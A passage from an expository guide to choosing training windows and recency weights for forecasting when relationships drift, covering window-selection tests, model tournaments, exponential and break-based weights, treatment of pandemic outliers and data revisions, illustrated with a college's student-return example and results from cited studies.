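The two-class and four-class windows pass all their comparisons. The eight-class window passes against the one-class and two-class windows but fails against the four-class window, so the college trains on the last four classes. If nothing had changed, this failure would occur by chance in only about one in 200 samples. If the college had tried every length, it would have chosen six classes, because the two extra classes change the average too little to fail a comparison.

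With only 20 such students a year, the allowed gap for the four-class window would be 10.2 points, and the college would use all eight classes. This would do little harm. If the true rates were 70.5% in the last four years and 79% before, the excess error would be about 0.0030 with eight classes and 0.0026 with four. With 200 students a year, it would be about 0.0019 with eight classes and 0.0003 with four, so the rule excludes the old data when they would add the most error.

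A longer window can pass even if a shorter one fails, for example when errors from two outdated periods cancel out. To save computing time, Huang and Wang also propose a version that tries only window lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, plus the previous window extended by one period. This version deletes data from before the chosen window, so the forecaster can't use them if an old relation returns.

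The total excess error provably grows with the number of roughly stable stretches in the history. Within a stretch, the relation may move by about as much as the estimation error. A history in which the relation moves back and forth a little every week can therefore count as one stable stretch, even though the small changes add up to a large total.

When the method was applied to weekly staffing of emergency departments in New York City, relying on data more than six months old cost twice as much as using only the previous week's data. The method reduced costs by 3% to 64%, depending on the alternative it was compared with.

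The forecaster still has to choose the threshold. Li and colleagues estimate it by resampling the data in the shorter window many times and refitting the model to each sample. They measure how much worse each refitted model does on the original data than the model fitted to that data, and set the threshold at a high percentile of these differences, such as the 90th. In their tests on simulated and real financial data, this method often did better than fixed windows and Huang and Wang's version.

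### A tournament over models and windows

These rules still require the forecaster to choose the type of model first. Capponi and colleagues treat every combination of model type, settings and training window as a separate candidate, and choose among them in a tournament:

1. In every past month, set aside a fifth of the days for validation. Train each candidate on the remaining days in its window.
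2. Draw one candidate at random and compare it with each of the others.
3. Keep only the candidates that beat it, and repeat step 2 with those.
4. When no remaining candidate beats the one drawn, use that one for the forecast.

Each comparison uses the difference between two candidates' squared errors on the same validation days. The forecaster also has to choose how many months of validation data to use, which involves the same trade-off as choosing the training window. Capponi and colleagues choose this period separately for each pair of candidates. For each possible period, they estimate the noise in the average difference in squared errors, and how far that average departs from the averages over shorter periods beyond what noise would explain. They add these two estimates and use the period with the smallest total.

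The chosen model provably does nearly as well as the best candidate would have done in hindsight. The remaining gap comes from comparing candidates on limited and partly outdated data, and it grows slowly with the number of candidates.

### Seventeen industry portfolios

They tested the tournament on the daily returns of 17 US industry stock portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016. The models used 129 predictors, including earlier returns and economic indicators. The candidates were random forests and three kinds of linear regression, trained on the latest 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 months, or on the full history when that was shorter.

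The main alternatives chose from the same kinds of candidates but used a fixed validation period. The table gives each method's out-of-sample R², the fraction by which the method reduces squared error compared with always predicting a return of zero.

| Test period | Tournament | 32 months of validation | 128 months | Full history | Cross-validation on 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2016 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
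| June–October 1990 | 0.027 | 0.009 | −0.031 | −0.031 | −0.009 |
| May–October 2001 | 0.125 | 0.096 | 0.123 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| November 2007–June 2009 | 0.041 | −0.001 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.014 |

Over the whole period, the tournament had an R² of 0.049, which was 14% higher than the 0.043 of the best fixed validation period. Its squared error was about 0.6% lower. The tournament had the highest R² in all three recessions, but its lead was only 0.002 in 2001 and in the financial crisis.

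Every method in the table could choose among training windows, so the 14% isn't a gain over a fixed training window either. A long validation period probably favors candidates with long training windows, because they have trained on other days from the months it covers. The experiment therefore shows the value of adapting the validation period but gives only indirect evidence about the training window.

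The largest gain, in 1990, may have little to do with the recession. Only 33 to 37 months of records existed by then, so validating on 32 months left out at most the five oldest. From July, one of these was October 1987, when the stock market crashed. Leaving out these few months raised the R² from −0.031 to 0.009. Capponi and colleagues attribute the tournament's success to the oil shock of August 1990, which made earlier data less relevant, but excluding the crash could have had a similar effect.

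They also built portfolios from the forecasts and calculated each one's Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. With a portfolio that balanced expected return against risk, the ratio was 0.33 for the tournament and 0.30 for the best fixed validation period. In the recessions, the tournament's ratios were 0.187, 0.568 and 0.243, against 0.168, 0.559 and 0.220 for the best alternative each time. With a simpler portfolio that bet the same amount on every industry, the tournament's advantage over the whole period was only 0.005 (0.359 against 0.354).

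Capponi and colleagues call these ratios monthly, but they calculate each one from the daily returns within a month and then average over months. They also assume very low trading costs. They divide a cost of 0.04% a year by 252 trading days, so costs take only about 0.02% a year from their main portfolio. If each trade cost 0.04% of the amount traded, the total would be about 5.7% a year. The low cost assumption affects the size of the profits more than the comparison with fixed validation periods, since the methods using those periods traded slightly more than the tournament did.

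A college with twelve classes has too little data for a tournament, but it can add a second model to its backtest. For example, it can train a logistic regression and a random forest, each once on the last three classes and once on the full history, which gives four candidates. The college should tune each candidate separately and, if two perform almost equally well, prefer the simpler model.

### When cases are not independent

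The proofs behind the doubling method, Huang and Wang's rule and the tournament all assume that cases are independent. Real series often have runs of high or low values. Stock prices, for example, tend to swing more than usual for weeks at a time. Ten cases from such a run contain less information than ten independent cases.

Suppose the correlation between neighboring periods is 0.5 and halves with each further period. The variance of an average over a long window is then about three times as large as with independent cases, so the best window is about 44% longer if the true mean follows a steady trend. The difference can be larger when the correlation fades much more slowly. According to *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026), the best window for calibrating prediction intervals grows as T^(2/3) if the dependence fades quickly, where T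 is the length of the series. In one example with slowly fading dependence, it grows as T^0.8. Ignoring constant factors, these rates give windows of 100 and 251 periods for a series of 1,000.

Dependence also makes the tests reject long windows too often, because a run of high values can look like a break. Li and colleagues offer a version of their threshold computed by resampling blocks of consecutive cases, which keeps these runs intact. Capponi and colleagues report that their method works well on dependent data in experiments, but leave the theory for later work.

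Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, prove limits on the error for data that drift and depend on earlier values. If the dependence fades fast enough, it increases the estimation error but, for many models, hardly changes how quickly that error falls as cases are added. They also advise matching the model's complexity to the amount of data it effectively uses. A forecaster who shortens the window after a break should therefore also consider a simpler model.

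### Whether enough new data has arrived

After a sudden break, a forecaster may want to train only on new data but not know when there is enough. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026) propose a test for this, called CALIPER, in *When to Retrain after Drift*. Once a drift detector has raised an alarm, CALIPER determines when there is enough new data without repeatedly retraining the real model.

The test relies on the idea that similar situations should have similar outcomes. For each new observation, it predicts the next values of the series with several small regressions. One weights all the earlier post-drift observations equally, and the others give more and more weight to those most like the current one. The forecaster retrains when two conditions hold:

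- even the most local regression has enough similar cases for its number of coefficients
- the total prediction error never rises as the regressions become more local.

If the error does rise, the new data do not yet show a clear local pattern, and the forecaster keeps waiting.

Fujiwara and colleagues tried CALIPER on human motion, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic systems. They used three types of model and two drift detectors, and compared CALIPER with always waiting for 128, 512 or 2,048 new cases. The best fixed number varied widely. For a small neural network, 512 cases gave the best results on the chemical plant and the worst on human motion. CALIPER usually did nearly as well as the best fixed number, or better.

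CALIPER also usually did better than updating the old model a little with each new case. On the human motion data, the small neural network had a mean squared error of about 7 with CALIPER and 413 with gradual updating, which had evidently become unstable. Gradual updating had the lower error in one setting, a transformer (a larger type of neural network) on the car data, with 1.87 against 1.95 for the better of the two CALIPER versions.

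The test assumes that the change was sudden and that the alarm was correct. It suits sensor readings that arrive every second better than a college's yearly classes. Fujiwara and colleagues did not compare it with training on old and new cases together, although adding a few old cases can reduce the error when new ones are scarce.

CALIPER uses only the data, so for the same alarm it recommends the same number of new cases for a linear model as for a transformer. Since a flexible model generally needs more cases, a forecaster using one could treat the recommended number as a minimum.

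## Giving old data less weight, and averaging across windows

The rules described so far all drop data older than some cut-off. A forecaster can also keep the old data but give it less weight, average the forecasts from several windows, or fit a model to the old data and then update it on the new.

### Exponential weights

With exponential weights, a case j periods old gets the weight q^j, where the decay factor q lies between 0 and 1. To fit a regression, the forecaster multiplies each squared error by the weight of its case before adding up the results. Many machine-learning programs accept such weights as input.

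The half-life, ln(0.5)/ln(q), is the age at which a case counts half as much as a current one. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted periods whose average would have the same variance as the weighted average. It equals the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which for a long history comes to (1+q)/(1−q). A decay factor of q = 0.9 gives a half-life of about 6.6 periods and an effective sample size of 1.9/0.1 = 19 periods.

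| Decay factor | Half-life (periods) | Effective sample size (periods) | Best for random-walk steps of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 19 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 39 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 199 | 0.01 |

The last column is in standard deviations of the noise and assumes one case per period. It comes from a formula that Pesaran and colleagues give for a mean that follows a random walk with steps of size t. For such a mean, exponential weights are the best possible, and the best decay factor q satisfies t/s = (1−q)/√q, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. In the earlier example with steps of 0.05 and one case a year, these weights give an excess error of about 0.049, compared with 0.058 for the best window.

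With m cases per period, t becomes t√m. If the college's return rate drifts by one percentage point a year, the best decay factor is about 0.91 with 20 students a year and 0.39 with 2,000.

With exponential weights and q = 0.9, the effective sample size stays at about 19 periods whether the history covers 100 periods or 1,000. With equal weights, the variance keeps falling as the history grows. Pesaran and Pick point out in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* that exponential weights can therefore help only by reducing bias. If there is no drift, exponential weights always do worse than equal weights over the full history.

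The table gives the excess error for students with high grades, using a decay factor of 0.8 across the college's twelve classes. In the first two columns, their return rate fell from 80% to 70% three years ago.

| Training data | 20 students a year, rate fell | 5 students a year, rate fell | 20 students a year, no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three years | 0.0035 | 0.0140 | 0.0035 |
| All twelve years, equal weights | 0.0065 | 0.0091 | 0.0009 |
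| All twelve years, decay factor 0.8 | 0.0036 | 0.0076 | 0.0013 |

At the larger college, the weighted data do almost as well as the three-year window after the fall, even though the forecaster doesn't need to know when the fall happened. At the smaller college, they do better than either window. If nothing has changed, they do worse than the full history but much better than the last three years alone.

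### Optimal weights after one break

If the relation changed suddenly, smoothly declining weights are not ideal, because all the cases from before the break are equally outdated. Pesaran and colleagues show that the best weights then take two values, one for cases before the break and one for cases after it.

In the example with 30 old cases, 10 new ones and a break of 0.5, the average of the old cases has an expected squared error of d² + s²/n₁ = 0.283 as an estimate of the new mean. The average of the new cases has one of 0.100. The best combination weights each average by the inverse of its expected squared error, so each new case gets

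1 + n₁d²/s² = 8.5

times the weight of an old one. The excess error falls to 0.074, compared with 0.090 for the best single window and 0.100 for the new cases alone.

The 30 old cases count for as much as 3.5 new ones. Even an unlimited number of old cases would count for only s²/d², or four new ones, because more cases reduce the noise in the old average but not its bias. A forecaster who already has plenty of records from before a break therefore gains little by searching for more of them.

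With two breaks, giving the latest data the most weight may not be best. In one of their examples, a coefficient is 0.5 below its present value in the first 30 periods, 1.5 above it in the next 30, and at its present value in the last 40. The best weights for the three stretches are in the ratio 91 : 31 : 76, because the errors from the first stretch offset those from the second. This works only if the forecaster knows the direction and size of both breaks.

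In *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) had proposed a similar method, which gives each stretch between breaks its own weight. They also offered a version that uses cross-validation.

Boot and Pick show that, after one break, the optimally weighted forecast is an average of two ordinary forecasts, one from the full history and one from the data after the break. The full-history forecast gets a weight of 1/(1+ζ), where ζ is the squared size of the break divided by the variance of the estimated change. In the example, ζ is 0.25/0.133, or about 1.9, so the full-history forecast gets about 35% of the weight. When the break is one standard error in size, the two forecasts do equally well and each gets half.

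All these calculations assume that the forecaster knows the date and size of the break. Under that assumption, the optimal weights never do worse than the full history. But estimates tend to overstate the size of a break, so the mixture gives too much weight to the new data. For a break in the middle of the sample whose date is unknown, Boot and Pick find that the mixture forecasts better than the full history only if the break exceeds 1.75 standard errors. The threshold for using only the data after the estimated break is not much higher, at 1.95. The mixture forecast better than those data alone for nearly all break sizes and dates.

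### Averaging forecasts over many windows

A forecaster who doesn't know when the relation changed can avoid choosing a single window. Pesaran and Pick study a simple procedure:

1. Choose a shortest window with enough cases to fit the model.
2. Fit the same model to this window and to a series of longer ones, up to the full history.
3. Make a forecast from each window and take the plain average.

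Averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths gives old cases less weight, because the latest cases are in every window and the oldest are only in the longest. It doesn't require a break date, because windows that start after the break have no bias, while longer ones have lower variance. Pesaran and Pick prove that, after one break in a mean, the averaged forecast always has less bias than a forecast from the full history, though its variance may be higher. Clark and McCracken had earlier proposed a limited version of this method, which averages the forecast from one sliding window with the forecast from the full history.

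The table gives the excess error of each method in the example with 30 old and 10 new cases.

| Method | No break | Break of 0.3 | Break of 0.5 | Break of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, equal weights | 0.025 | 0.076 | 0.166 | 0.588 |
| New cases only | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Exponential weights, q = 0.95 | 0.033 | 0.059 | 0.106 | 0.324 |
| Exponential weights, q = 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.083 | 0.169 |
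| Average over windows of 5 to 40 cases | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.093 | 0.250 |
| Optimal weights, break known | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.074 | 0.091 |

Dropping the old cases does worse than using the full history if the break is smaller than 0.37. The threshold is about 0.26 for q = 0.9, 0.21 for averaging over windows and 0.17 for q = 0.95. These three methods also lose less than dropping the old cases does when nothing has changed. After a large break, they do much worse than using the new cases alone, because they still give the old cases substantial weight.

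### When the forecaster has to estimate the break

Pesaran and colleagues also derive "robust weights" by averaging the optimal weights over all possible break dates. In a long series of T periods, the weight of period t is roughly proportional to −ln(1−t/T), whatever the size of the break. With 100 periods, the latest one counts about 6.6 times as much as period 50. If the relation has not changed, these weights roughly double the excess error from training on the full history, but with 100 periods this adds only about 1% to the total error.

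They compared the methods in simulations of 100 periods in which the mean changed. The table gives each method's mean squared forecast error divided by that of a forecast using the full history. Break and step sizes are in standard deviations of the noise, and the breaks came after period 90.

| Method | Break of 0.5 | Break of 2 | Steps of 0.02 | Steps of 0.05 | Steps of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
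| Data after estimated break | 1.030 | 0.262 | 1.144 | 1.105 | 0.511 |
| Optimal weights, estimated break | 1.014 | 0.263 | 1.121 | 1.085 | 0.510 |
| Robust weights | 0.931 | 0.662 | 1.007 | 0.958 | 0.620 |
| Average over windows | 0.940 | 0.706 | 1.005 | 0.959 | 0.644 |
| Exponential weights, q = 0.95 | 0.916 | 0.579 | 1.015 | 0.956 | 0.557 |
| Exponential weights, estimated q | 0.984 | 0.337 | 1.022 | 0.995 | 0.455 |

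When the break was small, having to estimate it removed the advantage of optimal weights. They did slightly worse than the full history, while all the methods that don't use a break date did better. When the break was two standard deviations, its date was easy to estimate, and the methods that used that date cut the error by nearly three quarters.

When the mean moved in steps of only 0.02, every method in the table did worse than using the full history. Averaging over windows was just 0.5% worse, while using only the data after an estimated break was 14% worse.

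Knowing even roughly when the break happened helps a lot. When the robust weights allowed only for breaks in about the last quarter of the series, the ratio for a break of two standard deviations fell from 0.662 to 0.480. A college that suspects a change in the last few years, but can't name the year, could limit its weights in the same way.

### Results on real series

Pesaran and colleagues tested the methods by forecasting economic growth in nine industrialised countries from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The data began in 1979 and the forecasts ran from 1994 to 2009. The table gives the mean squared error of the one-quarter-ahead forecasts, relative to that of forecasts using the full history.

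| Method | Average of nine countries | Countries where it beat the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Data after estimated break | 1.17 | 2 |
| Optimal weights, estimated break | 1.06 | 4 |
| Robust weights | 0.92 | 9 |
| Average over windows | 0.99 | 7 |
| Exponential weights, q = 0.95 | 0.91 | 8 |
| Exponential weights, q = 0.98 | 0.96 | 9 |

For forecasts four quarters ahead, the average gain from a decay factor of 0.95 disappeared, and it did worse than the full history in five of the nine countries. In the United States, it cut the error of these longer forecasts by 41% in 1994–2000 but raised it by 89% in 2001–2006, so choosing it for its results in the first period would have made forecasts worse in the second. A factor of 0.98, which discounts old data more slowly, cut the error by 16% in the first period and raised it by 16% in the second.

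Averaging over windows was the more cautious choice, with small gains and small losses. Pesaran and Pick got a similar result for weekly returns on futures for 20 stock market indices. Averaging within a sliding window of three years had the lowest typical error of the methods they tried. Its error was 3.2% lower than that from using only the data after an estimated break, but only 0.2% lower than that from using the full history. The difference from the full history was not significant for any index.

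In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, Serafin and Nitka (2025) forecast next-day prices in Germany, Spain and New England from 2021 to 2024, a period that included an energy crisis. Averaging forecasts from six training windows, three of 8 to 16 weeks and three of about two years, was usually more accurate than averaging forecasts from all 673 windows between 56 and 728 days. A single 728-day window was usually the least accurate of the three methods. They did not test histories longer than two years, so the comparison supports mixing short and long windows but provides little evidence about much older data.

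They also chose training days by similarity instead of age. Their method finds the past days whose prices, expected demand and fuel costs were closest to those of the day they want to predict, and fits the model to those days. It reduced errors by up to 10% compared with the window-based methods. Part of the gain may come from averaging, since the full version also combines forecasts based on different numbers of similar days.

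### Recency weights in machine-learning models

Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, combine three weighting schemes: equal weights for all past periods, exponential weights, and all the weight on the latest period. Cross-validation chooses the decay factor and the share of each scheme. If the data show no drift, the method can weight all periods equally, which is impossible with a fixed decay factor below 1.

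Their theory treats drift as many small random changes around a common distribution, so the relation tends to return towards its average. In one version, with very large samples in every period, the best weighting gives the latest period the most weight and all earlier periods an equal, smaller weight. Data from twenty periods ago are then as useful as data from five periods ago. Under a random walk, where the relation has no average to return to, data keep losing value as they age.

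The method beat the standard weighting schemes at predicting stock market volatility and the length of New York taxi rides. Jeong and colleagues also improved a range of existing models of dated yearbook photographs by using the method to fine-tune them.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) likewise learns how fast the weight on old data should decay from validation data, together with the model's other settings, to follow how a person's movements adapt over time. Weighting by the learned rate did almost as well as weighting by the true rate, and better than equal weights. The right rate differed between users, which is a reason to estimate it for each one.

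Hemachandran and Anand (2026), in *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI*, tested ten decay rates in a model based on decision trees that detects attacks on computer networks. The best rate corresponded to a factor of about 0.95 per period. Under sudden drift on older benchmarks, their system lost 0.61 percentage points, compared with 6.04 for a random forest. On a newer dataset, it tied for the best score but was no longer more resistant to drift.

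This is weak evidence for exponential weights. The system also retrained on sliding windows and adjusted its decision threshold each time, either of which could explain the gain. The order of the cases came from artificial timestamps, so their age may have had little to do with real time.

### Fitting on old data and updating on new

A forecaster can also fit a model to the long history and then adjust it using recent cases. For a simple average, this can give the same result as optimal weighting. In the example, the forecaster would count the old average as 3.5 cases and add the ten new ones. In a regression, the forecaster can get a similar effect by penalizing moves away from the old coefficients. For a neural network or a model built from many decision trees, the result depends on how long and how strongly the forecaster trains on the new data. The old bias remains if the model is updated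 too little, while updating it too much amounts to training on the new cases alone.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, tested a version of this on acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Their data covered 141,696 hospital patients in Kansas between 2010 and 2017. They treated 2010–2011 as old data and each later year in turn as new:

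1. Fit a model to the old data.
2. Continue training this model on the new data.
3. Fit a second model to the new data alone.
4. Combine the predictions of the updated model and the second model, using a logistic regression to decide how much each should count.

When only a quarter of the new training data was used to predict any kidney injury, the original model beat the new one in 2012–2014 but lost to it in 2015–2017. We would expect this from bias and variance, because the new model had few cases throughout, while the original became more outdated each year. The combined model beat both in all six years, with an average AUROC 0.02 above the original model's and 0.03 above the new one's.

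With all the new training data, the reported average gains were 0.02 over the old model and 0.04 over the new one. These figures conflict with the statement that the new model beat the old one every year, since the gain over the better model should be smaller. Zhang and colleagues may have swapped the two numbers.

They also tested on randomly chosen patients from the same year as the new data, so the study doesn't show how well the combined model would predict the following year. They didn't fit a single model to the old and new data together, so although the results are good evidence that the old data were still useful, they don't show that updating beats training on the full history. A college that wants to try updating should compare it with both the full history and an exponentially weighted version of it in the same backtest.

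## Crisis years, revised data and conditions that return

Forecasters who use short windows or decaying weights assume that the latest data are the best guide to the next period. This can be wrong even when the relation drifts, because the last few years may include a crisis that is now over, or the next year may resemble one from decades ago. The newest figures may also be provisional.

### How a few extreme months distort a model

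Suppose a forecaster averages the last 20 quarters, and one of them was ten noise standard deviations below normal. That quarter pulls the average down by half a standard deviation, which adds 0.25 to the excess error, five times the usual 0.05 from having only 20 cases. In an average of 200 quarters, the same quarter adds 0.0025, half the usual 0.005.

Adding more data dilutes a crisis much less in a regression, because an observation's influence on the slope grows with the square of the distance between its input and the average input. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) estimate that shocks to the US economy in April 2020 were about 70 times their normal size. If a model predicts each month's change from the previous month's, an input that large has about as much influence as 4,900 ordinary months, while their whole sample, from December 1988 to May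 2020, had only 378 months.

A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several series from the past values of all of them. In a VAR of monthly US figures on jobs, spending and prices, treating spring 2020 like any other data made the results explosive, meaning that the estimated effects of a shock kept growing instead of fading.

### Letting the noise jump, or leaving the months out

Lenza and Primiceri's remedy keeps the crisis months but assumes that the noise was larger then:

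1. Give March, April and May 2020 each a factor that multiplies the standard deviation of the noise, and estimate these factors from the data.
2. From June, let the factor fall back towards 1 at a steady rate.
3. Divide each month's inputs and outcomes by that month's factor, and fit the model as usual.

The estimated factors were about 17, 70 and 20. Step 3 in effect weights each month by one over the square of its factor, so the three months together get less than a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary month. This explains why the model behaved almost exactly like one fitted to data ending in February 2020.

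The forecasts differed more in their uncertainty. Lenza and Primiceri started by assuming that the extra noise would shrink by 20% a month, which leaves the noise in May 2021 at about 2.3 times its normal size. A forecaster who drops the crisis months assumes that noise returns to normal immediately. In 2020, Lenza and Primiceri warned that this "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but they had no later outcomes to test the warning against. In *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they say only that it "may underestimate uncertainty".

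Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, used a VAR covering eleven US series from 1964 onwards. They left the pandemic months out when estimating its coefficients, using data only up to January 2020, but started each forecast from the latest figures. They published monthly forecasts from April 2020 to August 2021.

The first forecasts were poor. In April 2020, the model predicted 5.2% unemployment for the second quarter, and the actual rate was 13.1%. By May the data included the collapse, and the model predicted that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, but GDP had recovered by mid-2021. Including the spring data in the estimation would have made the May forecast worse, because the model would have predicted GDP more than 40% down at the end of 2020 instead of about 20%. From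 July 2020, the forecasts were about as accurate as the median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters.

Schorfheide and Song compared four treatments of the crisis months in forecasts for 2021. The central forecasts were mostly similar, but the ranges around them differed. Ending the training data in January 2020 gave the narrowest ranges, followed by dropping only March to June 2020, and then by treating every month as ordinary. Lenza and Primiceri's method gave the widest ranges, because the estimated noise faded slowly. Schorfheide and Song thought the method's range for GDP was unreasonably wide, although its central GDP forecast in January 2021 was slightly more accurate than the others.

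They recommend dropping March to June 2020 from the training data and keeping the later months, and they still call this promising in the 2024 journal version. They judged the forecasts from graphs because 17 months from a single crisis are too few to show how often the outcome would fall within each method's forecast range.

Later work has not settled on either remedy. Cascaldi-Garcia, in *Pandemic Priors*, treats dropping the pandemic months as one end of a scale and finds that the best setting ignores most, but not all, of their information. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, allow both temporary and lasting changes in the noise and find that this fits the pandemic period best. In an earlier draft, they reported that treating outliers as missing gave "strikingly tight" forecast ranges, which supports Lenza and Primiceri's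 warning. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) uses both remedies, treating the outliers as missing in one step and estimating a jump in the noise in another.

### Starting from a crisis value

Dropping crisis months from the estimation does not help if the forecast itself starts from a crisis value. Schorfheide and Song's forecast of May 2020 had this problem. Its coefficients were estimated on data from normal times, when shocks had lasted, and the model applied them to April's collapse.

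Boug, Hungnes and Kurita (*Getting Back on Track*, 2024) studied this problem with Norwegian household consumption, which fell by almost 20% in the first half of 2020. They treated the nine quarters from early 2020 to early 2022 as extreme and compared two corrections. An innovational correction adds a separate term for each extreme quarter, so the quarter no longer distorts the coefficients, but its actual value is still used in the next predictions. An additive correction replaces the extreme value with the model's prediction, so later forecasts start from the normal path.

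The additive correction gave the most accurate forecasts of consumption after the pandemic, especially once the data included one normal quarter. The 2026 journal version reports the same result. The forecast evidence covers one country and at most nine quarters, but simulations and theory also support the result. The additive correction suits a crisis with a quick recovery. Boug and colleagues suggest that the innovational correction may be more suitable after a financial crisis or a war, when the economy may take years to recover.

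All these remedies assume that the crisis was a large shock that left the underlying relation unchanged. Schorfheide and Song point out that if the pandemic changed how the economy works, the forecaster should instead keep the newest data and perhaps discount the older data. The college must make the same decision about its 2020 entrants. If fewer of them returned because of a lockdown, their records are of little use for predicting 2022, but if the cause was a lasting move to online teaching, they may be the most useful records the college has.

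### When an old state returns

High inflation came back to the United States in 2021, and a ten-year window of US data ending in 2020 contained no example of it. *Learning under Concept Drift* describes methods that choose past cases by their similarity to the new case rather than by their date. Žliobaitė considers windows generally better for sudden drift, and this kind of selection better for gradual drift and returning conditions. A simple version for yearly or quarterly data has three steps:

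1. Choose a few measures of current conditions, such as inflation and unemployment, and put them on a common scale.
2. Calculate the distance between today's values and those of each past period.
3. Train on the closest periods, or give closer periods more weight.

Suppose 62% of the college's students return in ordinary years and 68% in recessions, when jobs are scarce. The college has twelve years of data, the first three from recession years, and a new recession has just begun. The table gives the excess error of a forecast for the coming class.

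| Training data | 20 students a year | 200 students a year |
|---|---|---|
| Last three years | 0.0075 | 0.0040 |
| Three recession years | 0.0036 | 0.0004 |
| All twelve years | 0.0030 | 0.0021 |

The last three years give the worst forecast whether there are 20 or 200 students a year. With 20, the recession years provide so few cases that the full history does slightly better. With 200, the recession years clearly give the best forecast, but their advantage would be smaller in practice because all three come from one recession and the next may differ from it.

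If the model includes unemployment as an input and can fit its effect, training on the full history may work about as well as selecting similar periods. Selection is more useful when conditions change many coefficients at once, or when the model is too simple to fit the effect.

Over a period that included an energy crisis, selecting similar days improved Serafin and Nitka's electricity price forecasts, described in the previous section. There is less evidence for economic crises. Schorfheide and Song mention work by Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), who explored forecasting the pandemic recession with a model fitted only to data from around the 2008 financial crisis. An old recession isn't always a good guide, though. In the stock-return experiments described earlier, during recessions a simple model trained on recent months often beat a forest trained on the full history.

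Selecting similar past periods also works only if the old conditions have already reappeared in the data. Schorfheide and Song's data included the high inflation of the 1970s, yet their forecasts from late 2020 put inflation at around 2% throughout 2021. Selection would probably not have helped, because inflation was still low when they made those forecasts.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, studied British inflation, which rose rapidly from mid-2021 to over 9% in 2022. They treat a run of growing errors in the same direction as a sign of a sudden shift, and adjust the model's constant term to correct the forecasts. The adjustment greatly improved accuracy. The method needs no past example of the new state, but the forecaster can apply it only after making some large errors.

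### When the newest figures are provisional

Statistical offices publish early estimates of GDP and inflation and then revise them. *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions* (Hännikäinen, 2016) simulates series in which each figure goes through 14 estimates before the final one, so the latest 14 quarters are always provisional. They make up 70% of a 20-quarter window but 14% of a 100-quarter window.

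Some data revisions, called "news", add information that nobody had at first, so the first estimate was the best possible forecast of the final figure. Others, called "noise", remove measurement error from the first estimate. Since the mid-1980s, revisions to US output growth have been mainly news, and those to inflation mainly noise.

For the ten periods immediately after a break, Hännikäinen predicted each series from its last value. The table shows each method's typical error relative to the error from training on the full history, with 100 periods of data before the break. Here the forecaster trains on the latest published figures and predicts the first estimate of the next value.

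| What changed at the break | Kind of revision | 20-period window | Exponential weights, q = 0.95 | Average over windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | News | 1.056 | 1.015 | 1.008 |
| Nothing | Noise | 1.039 | 1.017 | 1.005 |
| Dependence on the last value, up from 0.25 to 0.75 | News | 0.955 | 0.941 | 0.962 |
| Dependence on the last value, up from 0.25 to 0.75 | Noise | 0.919 | 0.902 | 0.945 |
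| Noise in the series, standard deviation tripled | News | 1.057 | 1.041 | 1.015 |
| Noise in the series, standard deviation tripled | Noise | 1.072 | 1.060 | 1.019 |

The kind of revision hardly changed the ranking. Across all the simulations, the full history was the most accurate in 52 of 108 cases with news revisions and 55 of 108 with noise revisions. It did badly mainly when the dependence on the last value changed a lot. Its lead also depended on how recent the break was. When Hännikäinen extended the forecasts to 20 periods, exponential weights and averaging over windows beat the full history in most cases.

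Revisions had more effect on which version of the data to use. A forecaster can train on the latest published figures, most of which have been revised many times, or on the first estimate for every period. The newest figure, from which the forecast starts, is itself a first estimate. In the simulations, training on first estimates generally gave better forecasts with news revisions, while training on the latest figures generally did better with noise revisions.

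Hännikäinen also forecast US inflation from 1982 to 1984 and GDP growth from late 2008 to early 2011, in each case just after an apparent break. For inflation, training on the full history was the most accurate method. The other methods' typical errors were 7.5% to 52.9% higher, and the 20-quarter window did worst. For GDP growth, the differences were smaller, and averaging over windows was slightly better than using the full history when the model was trained on the latest figures. Training on first estimates instead reduced the full history's error by 4.2% to 13.8%, even for inflation, where the revisions are mainly noise.

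These results cover only ten quarters for each series, and Hännikäinen chose the break dates by looking at graphs of the data. The inflation result may also be partly due to the return of lower inflation. A 20-quarter window ending in early 1982 contained only years of high inflation, while the full history began in 1965 and included several years with rates closer to those of 1983 and 1984. When Hännikäinen extended the test to early 1987, the 20-quarter window's disadvantage shrank from about 50% to between 9% and 19%.

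### Checks before fixing the window

A forecaster can find many of these problems by looking at the data year by year:

1. **Plot the number of cases.** A sudden jump or fall may come from a merger, a new admission rule or missing records.
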